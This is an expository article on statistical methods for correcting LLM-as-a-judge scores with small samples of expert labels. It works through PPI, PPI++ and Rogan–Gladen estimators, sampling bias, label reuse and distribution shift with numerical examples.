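# When Judge-Correction Estimators Fail in Model Evaluation and Training

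## How expert labels correct judge scores, and what the correction assumes

A judge-correction estimator is a statistical method for measuring the quality of an AI model's outputs when trustworthy assessments are expensive. An AI judge scores many outputs cheaply, and human experts assess a small subset of them. Comparing the judge's scores with the experts' assessments on this subset shows how far the judge's scores run too high or too low on average, and the estimator subtracts that error from the judge's average over the large set.

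Long before language models existed, survey statisticians combined a quick measurement of everyone with a careful measurement of a few. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) brought the technique to machine learning under the name PPI and tested it on data from fields such as proteomics, astronomy and ecology.

AI evaluation needs this correction because of "LLM-as-a-judge", the practice of having one large language model grade another's answers. Evaluators commonly report the share of answers the judge accepts as if it were the share that is correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how this biases the reported score. Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of correct answers and rejects 70 percent of incorrect ones. It will accept 48 percent of answers from a model that is right 30 percent of the time,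 and 84 percent from a model that is right 90 percent of the time. Its scores are too high for models that are right less than 75 percent of the time and too low for models above that level. In the paper's simulations, 95% confidence intervals computed from such raw scores almost never contained the true value, except at a few favorable settings.

The problem remains even when the judge agrees well with humans. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran significance tests directly on judge scores and found too many false positives, which are statistically significant results where no real difference exists. For many of the usual agreement measures, the risk was highest at "almost perfect" agreement, where researchers would feel safest.

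### One evaluation, worked through

Suppose a company wants to know what share of its support chatbot's answers are correct. It collects 10,000 answers. These are the target pool, the outputs about which it wants to make a claim. A judge gives each answer a score S, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and passes 6,800 of them. The company can afford 200 expert verdicts, so it picks 200 of the 10,000 answers at random and has its support engineers mark them. Their verdict is the expert label Y, again 1 or 0, and it defines what "correct" means here. The 200 answers that carry both a label and a score are the calibration sample. Say the (invented) results look like this:

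| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Experts fail | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

The residual of an answer is its expert label minus its judge score, Y − S. It is −1 for the 24 answers that the judge passed wrongly, +1 for the 12 that it failed wrongly, and 0 for the rest. The mean residual is therefore −12/200, or −0.06: the judge runs 6 points too generous. The difference estimator, which is PPI in its basic form, adds this mean residual to the judge's average over the pool:

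estimate = mean S in the target pool + mean (Y − S) in the calibration sample

The corrected score is 0.68 − 0.06 = 0.62, so the company would report 62 percent, compared with 68 percent from the raw judge scores and 60 percent from the 200 labels alone.

The same arithmetic can start from the labels. The experts passed 60 percent of the calibration sample. The judge passed 66 percent of that sample and 68 percent of the pool, which suggests that the 200 answers happened to be slightly worse than the 10,000. The difference estimator moves the experts' 60 percent up by the full 2 points. But an imperfect judge may not deserve that much trust, and Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, gave the adjustment a weight λ:

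estimate = mean Y in the calibration sample + λ × (mean S in the pool − mean S in the calibration sample)

With λ = 1 this is the difference estimator, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. For a mean, the most precise estimate uses λ = Cov(Y, S) / ((1 + n/N) Var(S)), where n is the number of labels, N is the size of the pool, and the covariance measures how closely labels and scores move together. In the chatbot example, λ is about 0.65, which gives an estimate of 0.60 + 0.65 × 0.02 = 0.613. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ when both samples come from the same source. Estimating λ from only a few labels causes further problems, which matter most for rare outcomes.

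The Rogan–Gladen estimator reaches its answer by another route and works only for yes/no judges. It comes from epidemiology, where the "judge" is an imperfect diagnostic test. Write q1 for the judge's sensitivity, the share of correct answers that it passes, and q0 for its specificity, the share of incorrect answers that it fails. If the true share of correct answers is θ, the judge will pass a share

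p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

of the pool: the correct answers it recognises plus the incorrect ones it lets through. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

In the calibration sample, q1 is 108/120 = 0.9 and q0 is 56/80 = 0.7, so the estimate is (0.68 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.38/0.6, or about 63.3 percent. The denominator is Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that does no better than chance. The estimate is undefined when the index is 0.

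A little algebra puts all three methods on one scale. If the estimated q1 and q0 come from the same calibration sample, the Rogan–Gladen estimate also equals the experts' 60 percent plus a multiple of the 2-point gap, and the multiple is 1 divided by Youden's index, here 1.67. So PPI++ adds 65 percent of the gap, the difference estimator all of it, and Rogan–Gladen two thirds more than all of it. The last of these makes sense if the pool truly contains better answers than the calibration sample, because a judge with an index of 0.6 registers only 60 percent of any real difference. When the 200 answers are a random draw from the pool, the gap is an accident of the draw and the multiple is far too large. (Which estimator survives which mismatch is a matter for the section on matching the pools.)

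Fiedler (2026) makes a related distinction between the methods in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Sensitivity and specificity describe the judge, so an evaluator might hope to reuse them for other chatbots, whereas the mean residual and λ describe the judge's behaviour on one particular model's answers.

### Where bias comes from

Let θ now be the share of the 10,000 answers that the engineers would pass if they had time to mark every one. Each label equals its judge score plus its residual, so two lines suffice:

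θ = mean S in the pool + mean residual in the pool

estimate = mean S in the pool + mean residual in the calibration sample

The judge's average appears in both and drops out when one subtracts:

estimate − θ = mean residual in the calibration sample − mean residual in the target pool

This equation holds exactly for any draw of labels. The left side, averaged over repeated draws, is the bias of the difference estimator. Random sampling makes the two means on the right equal on average, so the bias is zero.

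The identity does not require the judge to be accurate. Suppose a judge passes every answer, so its average over the pool is 100 percent. If the experts passed 60 percent of the calibration sample, the mean residual is −0.40 and the corrected estimate is 60 percent, the same as the estimate from the labels alone. A judge that reversed every expert verdict would also yield an unbiased estimate, but the interval would be about twice as wide as the one from the labels alone.

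Now suppose a judge would agree with the experts on 95 percent of the pool. Its only mistakes are accepting wrong answers about billing, but the experts marked only questions about passwords, where it makes no mistakes. The mean residual is 0 in the calibration sample and −0.05 in the pool, so the estimate is 5 points too high. Because the company would see no disagreement in the calibration sample, the reported interval would shrink to about one point on either side of the estimate, a fifth of the actual error.

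For PPI++ with a fixed weight, the identity is the same, with Y − λS in place of Y − S. Setting λ to zero discards the judge, and the bias is then the mean label in the calibration sample minus the mean label in the pool. Discarding the judge therefore doesn't protect against an unrepresentative sample. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* with 46,418 house-price records, making expensive houses two, five or ten times as likely to be labeled. Every method they tried gave biased estimates, including the classical analysis of labels alone, and the bias generally grew as the selection became stronger.

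### What judge quality buys

A good judge makes the interval narrower. When both samples are random and independent, the variance of the difference estimator is

variance = Var(Y − S)/n + Var(S)/N

and the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this. N is large and judge scores are cheap, so the first term dominates. (If the claim concerns exactly these 10,000 answers and no wider stream of them, the second term drops out, because the judge has scored them all.) Evaluating by labels alone has variance Var(Y)/n. The judge therefore helps when its residuals vary less than the labels do. With a very large pool, as Song and colleagues' algebra shows, this happens when Var(S) is less than twice the covariance of Y and S.

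For the chatbot, using the large-sample variance formula for each method, the results are:

| Method | Multiple of the 2-point gap | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels only | 0 | 60.0% | ± 6.8 points |
| PPI++ | 0.65 | 61.3% | ± 5.4 points |
| Difference estimator | 1 | 62.0% | ± 5.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 63.3% | ± 8.5 points |
| Raw judge score | none | 68.0% | ± 0.9 points |

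This judge agrees with experts on 82 percent of answers. Using its scores with PPI++ narrows the interval by about a fifth, a modest gain equivalent to adding roughly 120 expert labels. With Rogan–Gladen, the company would have done better to ignore the judge, because that formula divides the sampling variance by the square of Youden's index. At an index of 0.6, this almost triples the variance.

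Lee and colleagues asked when Rogan–Gladen is more precise than a plain human evaluation using the same number of labels. Their condition implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must get at least 85 percent of both kinds of answer right, even in the most favourable case, where the pool is unlimited and the model is right half the time. They then tested seven judges against the condition on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models' answers. None met it, though the stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came close. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark. So using the same judge may improve precision on one task and reduce it on another.

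### Bias, false precision and useless width

A corrected estimate can fail in three ways: it can be biased, its confidence interval can be too narrow, or its interval can be valid but too wide to support a decision. These failures have different remedies.

A biased estimate is off on average, however many times one repeats the study. More labels of the same kind narrow the interval around the wrong value, so coverage, the share of repeated studies whose interval contains the truth, gets worse. Raw judge scores, which have no correction, show this most plainly. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) took between 414 and 494 human votes for each of three Chatbot Arena match-ups between Claude Opus 4 and a rival. They had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the same answers, treated a random tenth of the votes as the calibration sample, and repeated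 the split 1,000 times. The raw-score intervals should have contained the true win rate 90 percent of the time. They contained it 0 percent of the time for GPT-4o-mini on the match-up with Gemini 2.5 Pro and for both judges on the one with Qwen3-235B. For GPT-5.2 on the Gemini 2.5 Pro match-up, coverage was nearly perfect because the judge's errors happened to cancel, which no one could have known from the raw scores alone.

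An interval can also be too narrow, usually because somebody trained the judge on the same labels that they later used to correct it. Such a judge has partly memorised the calibration answers, so its residuals are smaller on those labels than elsewhere, and the formula underestimates the judge's error. Song and colleagues measured this effect on the housing data. They trained a price predictor on 1,000 outside records and the study's 1,000 labelled records, then used those same 1,000 labels for the correction. For three of the four regression coefficients, the 90 percent intervals had coverage of only 47 to 54 percent. The interval for one of them was a third as wide as the interval from labels alone. When they trained the predictor only on the outside records, coverage was between 88 and 97 percent. The problem also disappeared when they trained it on the labelled records and 23,000 outside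 records, presumably because the predictor then memorised less of the labelled data. In practice, reusing the labels also causes some bias, since residuals that are too small correct too little.

An interval can also be valid but too wide to be useful. In the Chatbot Arena study by Chen and colleagues, Rogan–Gladen intervals contained the true win rate every time, but they were between 0.76 and 0.96 wide, on a quantity that can only lie between 0 and 1. From the same labels, the difference estimator gave widths of 0.35 to 0.44 and PPI++ gave 0.27 to 0.30, with coverage near the nominal 90 percent. The judges were poor, with Youden's indices between 0.14 and 0.46, and Rogan–Gladen divides by this index, so small values make its intervals wide. Fiedler reports an even worse judge: Mistral Large, judging the model Gemma 3 12B on biology questions, had an estimated index of 0.094, with an interval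 that included zero. At that index, a one-point change in the judge's pass rate would move the Rogan–Gladen estimate by almost eleven points. Even the PPI++ intervals in the Chatbot Arena study are too wide to tell most pairs of models apart, and narrowing them would take more labels or a better judge.

With its 200 labels, the company can see when an interval is too wide, but it can't see other failures. Chen, Song and their co-authors could count how often intervals missed the true value because they had the complete set of labels and ran the estimators as if they had only some of them. An ordinary evaluator can't check this, so a biased or overconfident result looks like a success.

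### Four conditions

The correction is valid when the calibration sample and the pool are comparable, the judge has not been tuned on the calibration labels, the same judge scores both samples, and there are enough labels for the normal approximation. The sections on drawing the expert sample, matching the pools and comparing models cover comparability. The section on drawing the sample also explains how to keep tuning labels separate from calibration labels. A separate section covers keeping the judge unchanged, and the section on rare outcomes covers the number of labels.

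**Comparable samples.** By the identity above, the difference estimator needs only the mean residual to match between the labelled and unlabelled answers. The evaluator cannot observe residuals for unlabelled answers, so the safe way to get a match is to randomly choose which answers to label. Song and colleagues consider both this condition and the independence of judge and labels largely untestable from the data, and advise evaluators to secure them through the design of the evaluation. An evaluator can compare the two samples on visible features such as topic or length, but a match on those does not prove that the residuals match.

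**The correction assumes that the judge has not seen the labels.** Many teams will try several prompts, keep the one that agrees best with the expert labels, and then use the same labels for the correction. This is a milder form of training the judge on those labels, which few teams would knowingly do. Arawjo observes that LLM-as-a-judge tools rarely separate the data for aligning a judge from the data for validating it. Nobody in this literature seems to have measured how much prompt selection alone reduces coverage. The reduction is probably far smaller than in the housing experiment, because picking among ten prompts leaves much less room for memorising than training a predictor does. Still, using separate labels for prompt selection and correction has little downside and removes the doubt.

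**The correction assumes that the same judge scores both the calibration sample and the pool.** The model, the prompt, the examples in the prompt and the settings must all match. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the balance of Yes and No among the judge's worked examples. Tilting the examples towards Yes raised measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one question-answering benchmark and 15.6 on another, without improving agreement with humans. An equal tilt towards No did little harm. If a team scored its calibration sample with balanced examples and its pool with tilted ones, the labels would correct the errors of a different judge from the one that scored the pool, and a shift of that size would remain in the corrected estimate. If the team used the tilted prompt on both samples, the mean residual would correct for the inflation, and at worst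 the interval would be wider.

**The experts must label enough answers.** The multiplier 1.96 assumes that averages roughly follow a bell curve, which they may not do with few labels. The problem is worse when the judge is accurate, because the labeled answers may include none of its errors. If a judge errs on 5 percent of answers and the experts mark 40, there is a 13 percent chance that the 40 contain no error, and then the estimated correction and its estimated variance are both zero. Arawjo's software, evalstats, does not report results for fewer than 15 human labels, a minimum that he describes as only loosely informed by his simulations. Lee and colleagues instead adjust the interval by adding a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, so that no estimated error rate is exactly zero. Chen and colleagues compute the interval on the log-odds scale, which keeps it between 0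 and 1.

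## Drawing the expert sample

Random selection is the safest way to choose which answers experts label, but people often choose a more convenient method. A company may already have expert verdicts on answers that users complained about. If it pays for new ones, it will be tempted to send its engineers interesting answers rather than hundreds of routine password resets. Those labels may well help the engineers improve the chatbot, but a correction built on either kind of sample can be badly off, because the judge's errors on the chosen answers differ from its errors in the target pool.

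### How samples stop being random

Users complain mostly about wrong answers. Suppose the company from the earlier example labels only answers that drew a complaint, and wrong answers are ten times as likely as correct ones to draw complaints. The judge still passes 90 percent of correct answers and fails 70 percent of wrong ones. The mean residual is about −0.25 in this sample, compared with −0.06 in the random sample, so the corrected score drops from 62 percent to 43 percent. Using the complaint labels alone would give a score of 13 percent.

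A team might instead run two judges and ask experts to label only the answers the judges disagree on. With pass/fail scores, exactly one judge is wrong on each of these answers, so the judges' error rate in this sample is a poor estimate of their error rate on other answers. When both judges pass an answer that states the wrong refund policy, no expert reads it.

Even a properly drawn random sample can stop being random if experts skip answers that are too hard or take too long. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) points out that correction methods assume an expert who reads a sampled text can assign its true label. This assumption fails when the text lacks the necessary information. For example, whether a support chatbot's answer is correct could depend on account settings that the transcript doesn't show.

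Old benchmark labels are free to use, but they cannot replace an expert-labeled sample from the present pool. Experts gave those labels to other answers, often written by a different model in response to different questions, so no answer in the present pool had any chance of being selected.

Similar problems are well known outside AI evaluation. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) discusses "selective labels", outcomes that can be observed only if someone made a particular decision earlier. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it approved the loan, and a hospital learns a test's result only if it ordered the test.

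### Completely at random, at random, not at random

Statisticians treat the unlabelled answers as missing data, and they classify the situation by what an answer's chance of getting a label depends on.

Labels are *missing completely at random* when an answer's chance of being labeled has nothing to do with the answer itself. If a random number generator picks 200 of the 10,000 answers for labeling, a wrong answer about billing is as likely to be picked as a correct one about passwords. Basic PPI assumes labels are missing in this way.

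Labels are *missing at random* when an answer's chance of being labeled depends only on things the company has recorded for every answer in the pool, such as topic, length or judge score. For example, the company might label 5 percent of billing answers and 1 percent of password answers, picking randomly within each topic. Despite the name, this sample overrepresents billing answers, but the company knows by how much and can correct for it.

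Labels are *missing not at random* when the chance that a label is missing depends on the label itself, even after accounting for everything on record. For example, two billing answers may have the same length and judge score, but one is correct and the other is wrong. If the user who got the wrong answer is more likely to complain, labels collected from complaints are missing not at random.

The same behaviour by experts can fall into either of the last two categories, depending on the company's records. Suppose experts skip hard questions. The labels are missing at random if every question in the pool has a difficulty rating and the experts choose randomly among questions with the same rating. If only the experts know which questions are hard, the labels are not missing at random. An evaluator cannot tell directly from the data which case holds, though Ulichney and Coston note that an evaluator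 can partly test whether every kind of item had some chance of a label.

### How a small skew ruins the interval

Suppose the judge's errors depend on difficulty. Easy questions make up 70 percent of the pool, and their mean residual is −0.02. On the hard questions, the other 30 percent, the judge accepts many plausible but wrong answers, and the mean residual is −0.20. The experts prefer easy questions, which end up as 90 percent of the calibration sample. Then:

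mean residual in the pool = 0.7 × (−0.02) + 0.3 × (−0.20) = −0.074

mean residual in the calibration sample = 0.9 × (−0.02) + 0.1 × (−0.20) = −0.038

bias = −0.038 − (−0.074) = +0.036

The corrected score is 3.6 points too high, because the correction removes only about half of the judge's generosity.

With 400 labels and a residual standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.3/√400, or 0.015, if the company has scored the whole pool. The bias is therefore 2.4 standard errors, while a 95% interval extends only 1.96 standard errors either way. The interval contains the true value only if chance happens to push the estimate down by at least 0.44 standard errors, which occurs about 33 percent of the time. Collecting more labels in the same way makes this worse:

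| Labels | 95% interval | Bias | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 5.9 points | +3.6 points | 78% |
| 200 | ± 4.2 points | +3.6 points | 60% |
| 400 | ± 2.9 points | +3.6 points | 33% |
| 800 | ± 2.1 points | +3.6 points | 8% |
| 1,600 | ± 1.5 points | +3.6 points | below 1% |

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of a sample mean, whether or not the sample is random. Applied to residuals, it gives the error of the difference estimator:

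estimate − θ = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the pool that has labels, and σ is the standard deviation of the residuals in the pool. ρ is the correlation, across the whole pool, between the residual and a marker that is 1 for labelled answers and 0 for all others. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation.

In a pool of 100,000 answers, 400 labels give f = 0.004, and the square root is 15.8. A bias of 0.036 then requires ρ = 0.036/(15.8 × 0.3), or about 0.008. A random draw from a pool of this size typically produces a correlation of 1/√(N − 1), or about 0.003, in either direction. The experts' preference for easy questions makes the correlation 2.4 times as large, although in most research even 0.008 would count as no relationship. The ratio matches the earlier 2.4 because ρ√(N − 1) is always the error measured in standard errors of a random sample.

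No one can estimate ρ from the labelled answers, because the marker is 1 for all of them. Meng could calculate it for polls about the 2016 US presidential election because the votes were later counted. For whether people said they would vote for Trump, ρ was about −0.005. At that value, an estimate from the replies of 2.3 million people, or 1 percent of eligible voters, is about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

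Meng concludes that for a given ρ, the error grows with the size of the population. With ρ at 0.0076, 400 labels from a pool of a million would give an error of 11 points. This may be too pessimistic for judge evaluation, where a constant ρ is not the natural assumption. If experts keep choosing nine easy questions for every hard one, the bias stays at 3.6 points whatever the pool's size, and ρ shrinks as the pool grows. Even so, an estimate from the 400 labels has the same mean squared error as one from about 60 random labels, and adding more labels with the same skew could never bring the error below that of about 70 random ones.

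Selection that depends on the label is harder to correct for. Song and colleagues oversampled expensive houses, defined as those above the 60th or the 80th percentile of price, and estimated the coefficients of a regression of price on income, night-time lights and road length. With tenfold weight on houses above the higher cutoff, the most expensive fifth of locations would supply about 71 percent of the labels. All six methods were biased, including the one that used only the labels, and moving the cutoff had no clear effect on the bias. The study plots the estimates but does not report coverage. Estimates were sometimes close to the truth, which Song and colleagues consider incidental.

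### Draw at random, or record the odds

The simplest repair is to choose the answers with a random number generator before any labelling starts, and have the experts mark all of them. The company should also shuffle the queue. If it sorts the answers by date and the experts run out of time halfway, the labels will cover only the earlier part of the period. With a shuffled queue, the answers marked so far are a random sample at any point, provided the experts don't stop because of what they have seen.

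Equal chances are not necessary. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) presents a related correction for text that a language model has labelled, called design-based supervised learning. It requires only that the researcher know each document's chance of getting an expert label, and that no document's chance be zero. Writing π for this chance, the difference estimator becomes

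estimate = mean S in the pool + (1/N) × sum of (Y − S)/π over the labelled answers

This is inverse-probability weighting. An answer enters the sum with probability π, and its residual is weighted by 1/π when it does, so on average it contributes its own residual.

In the skewed example, the experts labelled 360 of 70,000 easy answers and 40 of 30,000 hard ones, so each easy label counts 194 times and each hard one 750 times. The weighted mean residual is −0.074 on average, and the bias is gone as long as the answers within each group were chosen at random. The 95% interval is wider, at about ± 3.5 points compared with ± 2.9 for 400 answers drawn with equal chances, because much of the estimate now depends on the 40 hard labels.

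*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) describes a real audit with this design. A language model had checked 4,879 documents for names, race and other identifying details, before and after redaction. A human reviewer could check only about 100. Because long documents take more time to review, the plan was to select 80 of the 2,081 short documents and 20 of the 2,798 long ones. Each short document therefore had a selection probability of about 0.0384, and each long one about 0.00715. A separate random draw for each document produced 78 short documents and 25 long ones. Long documents made up 57 percent of the collection but only 24 percent of the labels, and the analysis used the known probabilities to correct for this. Sampling fewer long documents saves reading time but makes the result more sensitive to each verdict on a long document. In a simple weighted mean, changing one such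 verdict would shift the result by almost 3 points.

The chance of selection may also depend on the judge's score, and this makes it possible to rescue the plan of labelling disagreements. Instead of labelling only disagreements, the company can label, say, 20 percent of the answers on which its two judges disagree and 1 percent of those on which they agree. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) suggests a similar scheme for large text collections, oversampling promising texts but giving every text a known chance above zero. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a method called confidence-driven inference, which likewise builds the chances from an active choice of labels into its estimate. (Oversampling matters most for rare outcomes, which have their own section.)

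Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, worked out how to compute valid intervals for such designs. They assume that labels are missing at random and that each item's chance of being labeled is known and stays between two fixed limits, both strictly between 0 and 1. An investigator who already has all the judge scores and then chooses what to label can guarantee these conditions by design. The intervals come from the bootstrap, which redraws the data many times with replacement and recomputes the estimate each time. The researchers tested the method in seven regression experiments on four real datasets, with 500 simulated studies for each experiment. One experiment labeled about 250 examples from each of four kinds of protein region, and another drew fixed numbers from four age groups in census data. Coverage was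 close to the intended 90 percent, or slightly above it in two of the experiments.

Stratification means drawing a fixed number of answers from each group, which prevents a sample from containing almost no hard questions by chance. It also lets a company use more of its labels where the judge's errors vary more. If residuals had a standard deviation of 0.2 on easy questions and 0.45 on hard ones, splitting 400 labels equally between the two groups would give an interval of ± 2.7 points, against ± 3.0 for a simple random draw. The simple random draw would need about 100 more labels to match that. Kluger and colleagues warn that their bootstrap for stratified samples is designed for a few large groups, so it doesn't suit a pool divided into hundreds of tiny topics.

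Labelling whole clusters is often cheaper than labelling scattered items, and for a chatbot the natural cluster is a conversation. But if a ten-answer conversation starts from a misunderstanding, the judge may misread all ten answers. Treating their labels as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow. Resampling whole conversations in the bootstrap corrects this.

If nobody recorded each answer's chance of being labelled, an evaluator can estimate it by modelling which answers got labels. Song and colleagues describe "doubly robust" methods, which combine such a model with a prediction of the missing labels and remain valid if either is correct. These methods still assume that labels are missing at random, so they would not fix the complaint sample, where no recorded feature distinguishes the wrong answer that drew a complaint from the correct one that looked just like it.

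### Why weighting cannot reach an answer with no chance

Weighting uses labelled answers to represent similar unlabelled ones. If the experts label only answers to easy questions, no labelled answers represent those to hard questions. The labels would be the same whether the mean residual on hard questions was −0.20, zero or +0.20. The true score would be different in each case, so no formula that uses only these data can be right in all three.

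Software will still return an estimate. If it uses the formula above, the hard questions add nothing to the sum, which amounts to assuming that the judge is right about them on average. With the residuals from the example, the estimate is 6 points too high. Some programs divide by the sum of the weights instead of N, which assumes that the judge's average error is the same on hard questions as on easy ones. In the same example, that estimate is 5.4 points too high.

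Giving an answer a tiny chance of selection is almost as bad as giving it none. In a pool of 100,000, an answer with a 1 in 5,000 chance counts 5,000 times if it is drawn, so drawing a single one that the judge wrongly passed would lower the estimate by 5 points. More often, no such answer is drawn, and the estimate is slightly too high, with no sign in the data that anything is missing. Kluger and colleagues therefore require a lower limit on the chances, not just a value above zero.

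To report its results honestly, the company can either give every kind of answer a reasonable chance of being labelled or limit its claim to the questions its experts could have labelled. With disagreement sampling, the first option means labelling some answers where the judges agree.

### Skipped answers and bounds

When experts skip answers in a random sample, the company can go back and have some of them marked. Suppose it draws 400 answers and the engineers mark 340, with a mean residual of −0.05. It then picks 20 of the 60 skipped answers at random and gives a senior engineer as much time as she needs to mark them. Each of the 20 stands for three skipped answers, so if their mean residual is −0.25, the combined mean residual is 0.85 × (−0.05) + 0.15 × (−0.25) = −0.08. Ignoring the skipped answers would have made the corrected score 3 points too high. Survey researchers have long used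 this method to follow up people who don't respond, but there seems to be little work on it for judge correction.

Even the senior engineer may be unable to judge some answers, because the transcript lacks the facts. Before labelling starts, the company can decide to treat "cannot tell" as a verdict and give it a value, perhaps the same as a fail. The engineer can then label these answers instead of skipping them, although this changes what the score means.

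Otherwise, the company can report bounds. If 5 of the 20 follow-up answers remain undecided, they represent 15 of the original 400, or 3.75 percent of the pool. Counting them all as wrong gives the lower bound, and counting them all as correct gives the upper bound, 3.75 points higher. Sampling error then widens the range at both ends. These bounds require no assumption about why the experts couldn't decide, but they are useful only when few labels are missing. Without the follow-up, the 60 skipped answers would put the bounds 15 points apart. If the 400 labels came from complaints rather than a random draw, 99.6 percent of a pool of 100,000 would be missing, and the bounds would run from almost 0 to almost 100 percent.

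In *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) also find that worst-case bounds can be too loose in practice, and they propose a tighter one for models trained on unrepresentative patients. They reweight the patients by the causes of selection that are observed in the target population, such as income, and take the worst case over those that are not. The bound requires that the outcome not affect selection once all these causes are accounted for, so it would not cover users who complain because an answer is wrong. It also applies to a loss that cannot be negative, such as the judge's error rate, whereas the correction depends on residuals, which can be positive or negative.

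A rougher approach is to try several values of ρ in Meng's formula. With 400 labels from a pool of 100,000 and a residual standard deviation of 0.3, each 0.001 change in ρ shifts the estimate by about half a percentage point. Meng suggests taking plausible values from similar datasets whose true averages later became known. A company that once labelled an entire pool could calculate what ρ would have been if it had labelled only the complaints, though applying that value to a new chatbot would be a guess.

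### Using the same labels twice

A perfectly random sample can still fail if the labels in it helped to shape the judge. In the housing experiment by Song and colleagues, where a price predictor had seen the labels that later corrected it, the damage depended on how many outside records diluted the 1,000 reused ones. Over 200 runs of each version, the coverage of the 90 percent intervals was:

| Outside records | Share of training data reused | Intercept | Income | Night-time lights | Road length |
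|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 | 4% | 91.5% | 91.5% | 92% | 93% |
| 4,600 | 18% | 72.5% | 83% | 70% | 92.5% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 47% | 51% | 54% | 88% |

In the bottom row, the intervals for the intercept and road length had shrunk to about a third of their width with labels alone. The interval for road length still contained the true value 88 percent of the time, but the one for the intercept did so less than half the time. An analyst who saw only the widths would have had no reason to trust one more than the other. PPI++ had the same coverage as basic PPI throughout the table, presumably because its weight depends on the same residuals, which make the predictions look more accurate than they are.

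Choosing a judge prompt by its score on the calibration labels risks the winner's curse. The best score usually reflects luck as well as quality, so it will overstate how good the prompt is. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) gives choosing a model by its benchmark score as an example. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns of the same effect when researchers compare prompts and report the best one's performance on the labels used to compare them.

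Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a team compares ten prompts on 200 labels. All ten produce scores that are 10 points too high on average, and the standard error of each mean residual is 3 points. The team keeps the prompt whose mean residual is closest to zero and corrects its scores with the same labels. If the prompts' sampling errors were independent, this correction would be too small by 4.6 points on average, leaving the corrected score too high by that amount, and the coverage of a 95% interval would be 78%. In practice, prompts for one model will share many of their mistakes. If their sampling errors had a correlation of 0.8, the bias would be about 2 points and coverage about 91%. Different judge models probably share fewer mistakes, so choosing among judges on the calibration labels should do more harm than choosing among prompts.

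Most teams would pick the prompt that agrees best with the experts. Whether this causes the same bias depends on the kinds of mistakes the judge makes. If they are all wrong passes, the prompt with the best agreement also has the mean residual closest to zero, so the bias is the same. If wrong passes and wrong fails are equally common, picking by agreement leaves the mean residual unbiased and only makes the interval a little too narrow.

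*Large Language Models* (2024), a framework for economists, recommends using validation labels both to choose the model and prompt and to remove bias. A team that does both has to split its labels, and setting aside 50 of 200 to choose the prompt widens the final interval by about 15 percent. A team that trains its own judge can avoid this loss by cross-fitting, which means dividing the labels into parts and scoring each part with a version of the judge trained on the others. Song and colleagues stress that all tuning must stay inside the training parts. The team must also score the pool with every version.

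The labels for tuning don't have to be a random sample, since they are used only to find a good prompt. They can come from complaints, disagreements between judges, and old benchmark answers, which may even work better than random answers because they contain more of the judge's mistakes.

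## Checking that the labelled and unlabelled pools match

A company that had experts label 200 randomly chosen chatbot answers in March will want to reuse those labels in September. By then the company may have updated the chatbot, and customers may be asking about other things. Unlike labels from experts who skipped the hard questions, the March labels represent the pool they were drawn from, but that pool differs from the September target pool. A team has the same problem when it calibrates a judge on a public benchmark and applies the correction to its own users' questions.

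Whether the old labels can still be used depends on what changed. Under *label shift*, the share of correct answers changes, but correct answers as a group look the same as before, and so do wrong ones. A judge that passed 90 percent of correct answers in March therefore still passes 90 percent of them in September. Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, consider this assumption reasonable when the label causes the observed data, as a disease causes symptoms. An epidemic increases the number of patients but doesn't change their typical symptoms.

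*Covariate shift* means that the mix of recorded features, such as length, topic or language, changes, while the share of correct answers among those with the same features stays the same. Judge correction also needs the judge's errors to stay the same among answers with the same features. *Towards the Efficient Inference by Incorporating Automated Computational Phenotypes under Covariate Shift* (Ying, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adds this condition for medical records, with an algorithm's diagnosis in place of the judge's score and a doctor's chart review in place of the expert label.

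The judge's error rates can also change within a single kind of answer, even if nobody has changed the judge. For example, the new chatbot may phrase its mistakes more confidently, so the judge passes more of them.

### When the share of correct answers changes

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and that 25 percent of answers were correct in March and 50 percent are correct in September. The judge passed 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 45 percent of the March calibration sample, so the mean residual was −0.20. It passes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60 percent of the September pool, where the mean residual is −0.10 because there are fewer wrong answers for the judge to pass by mistake.

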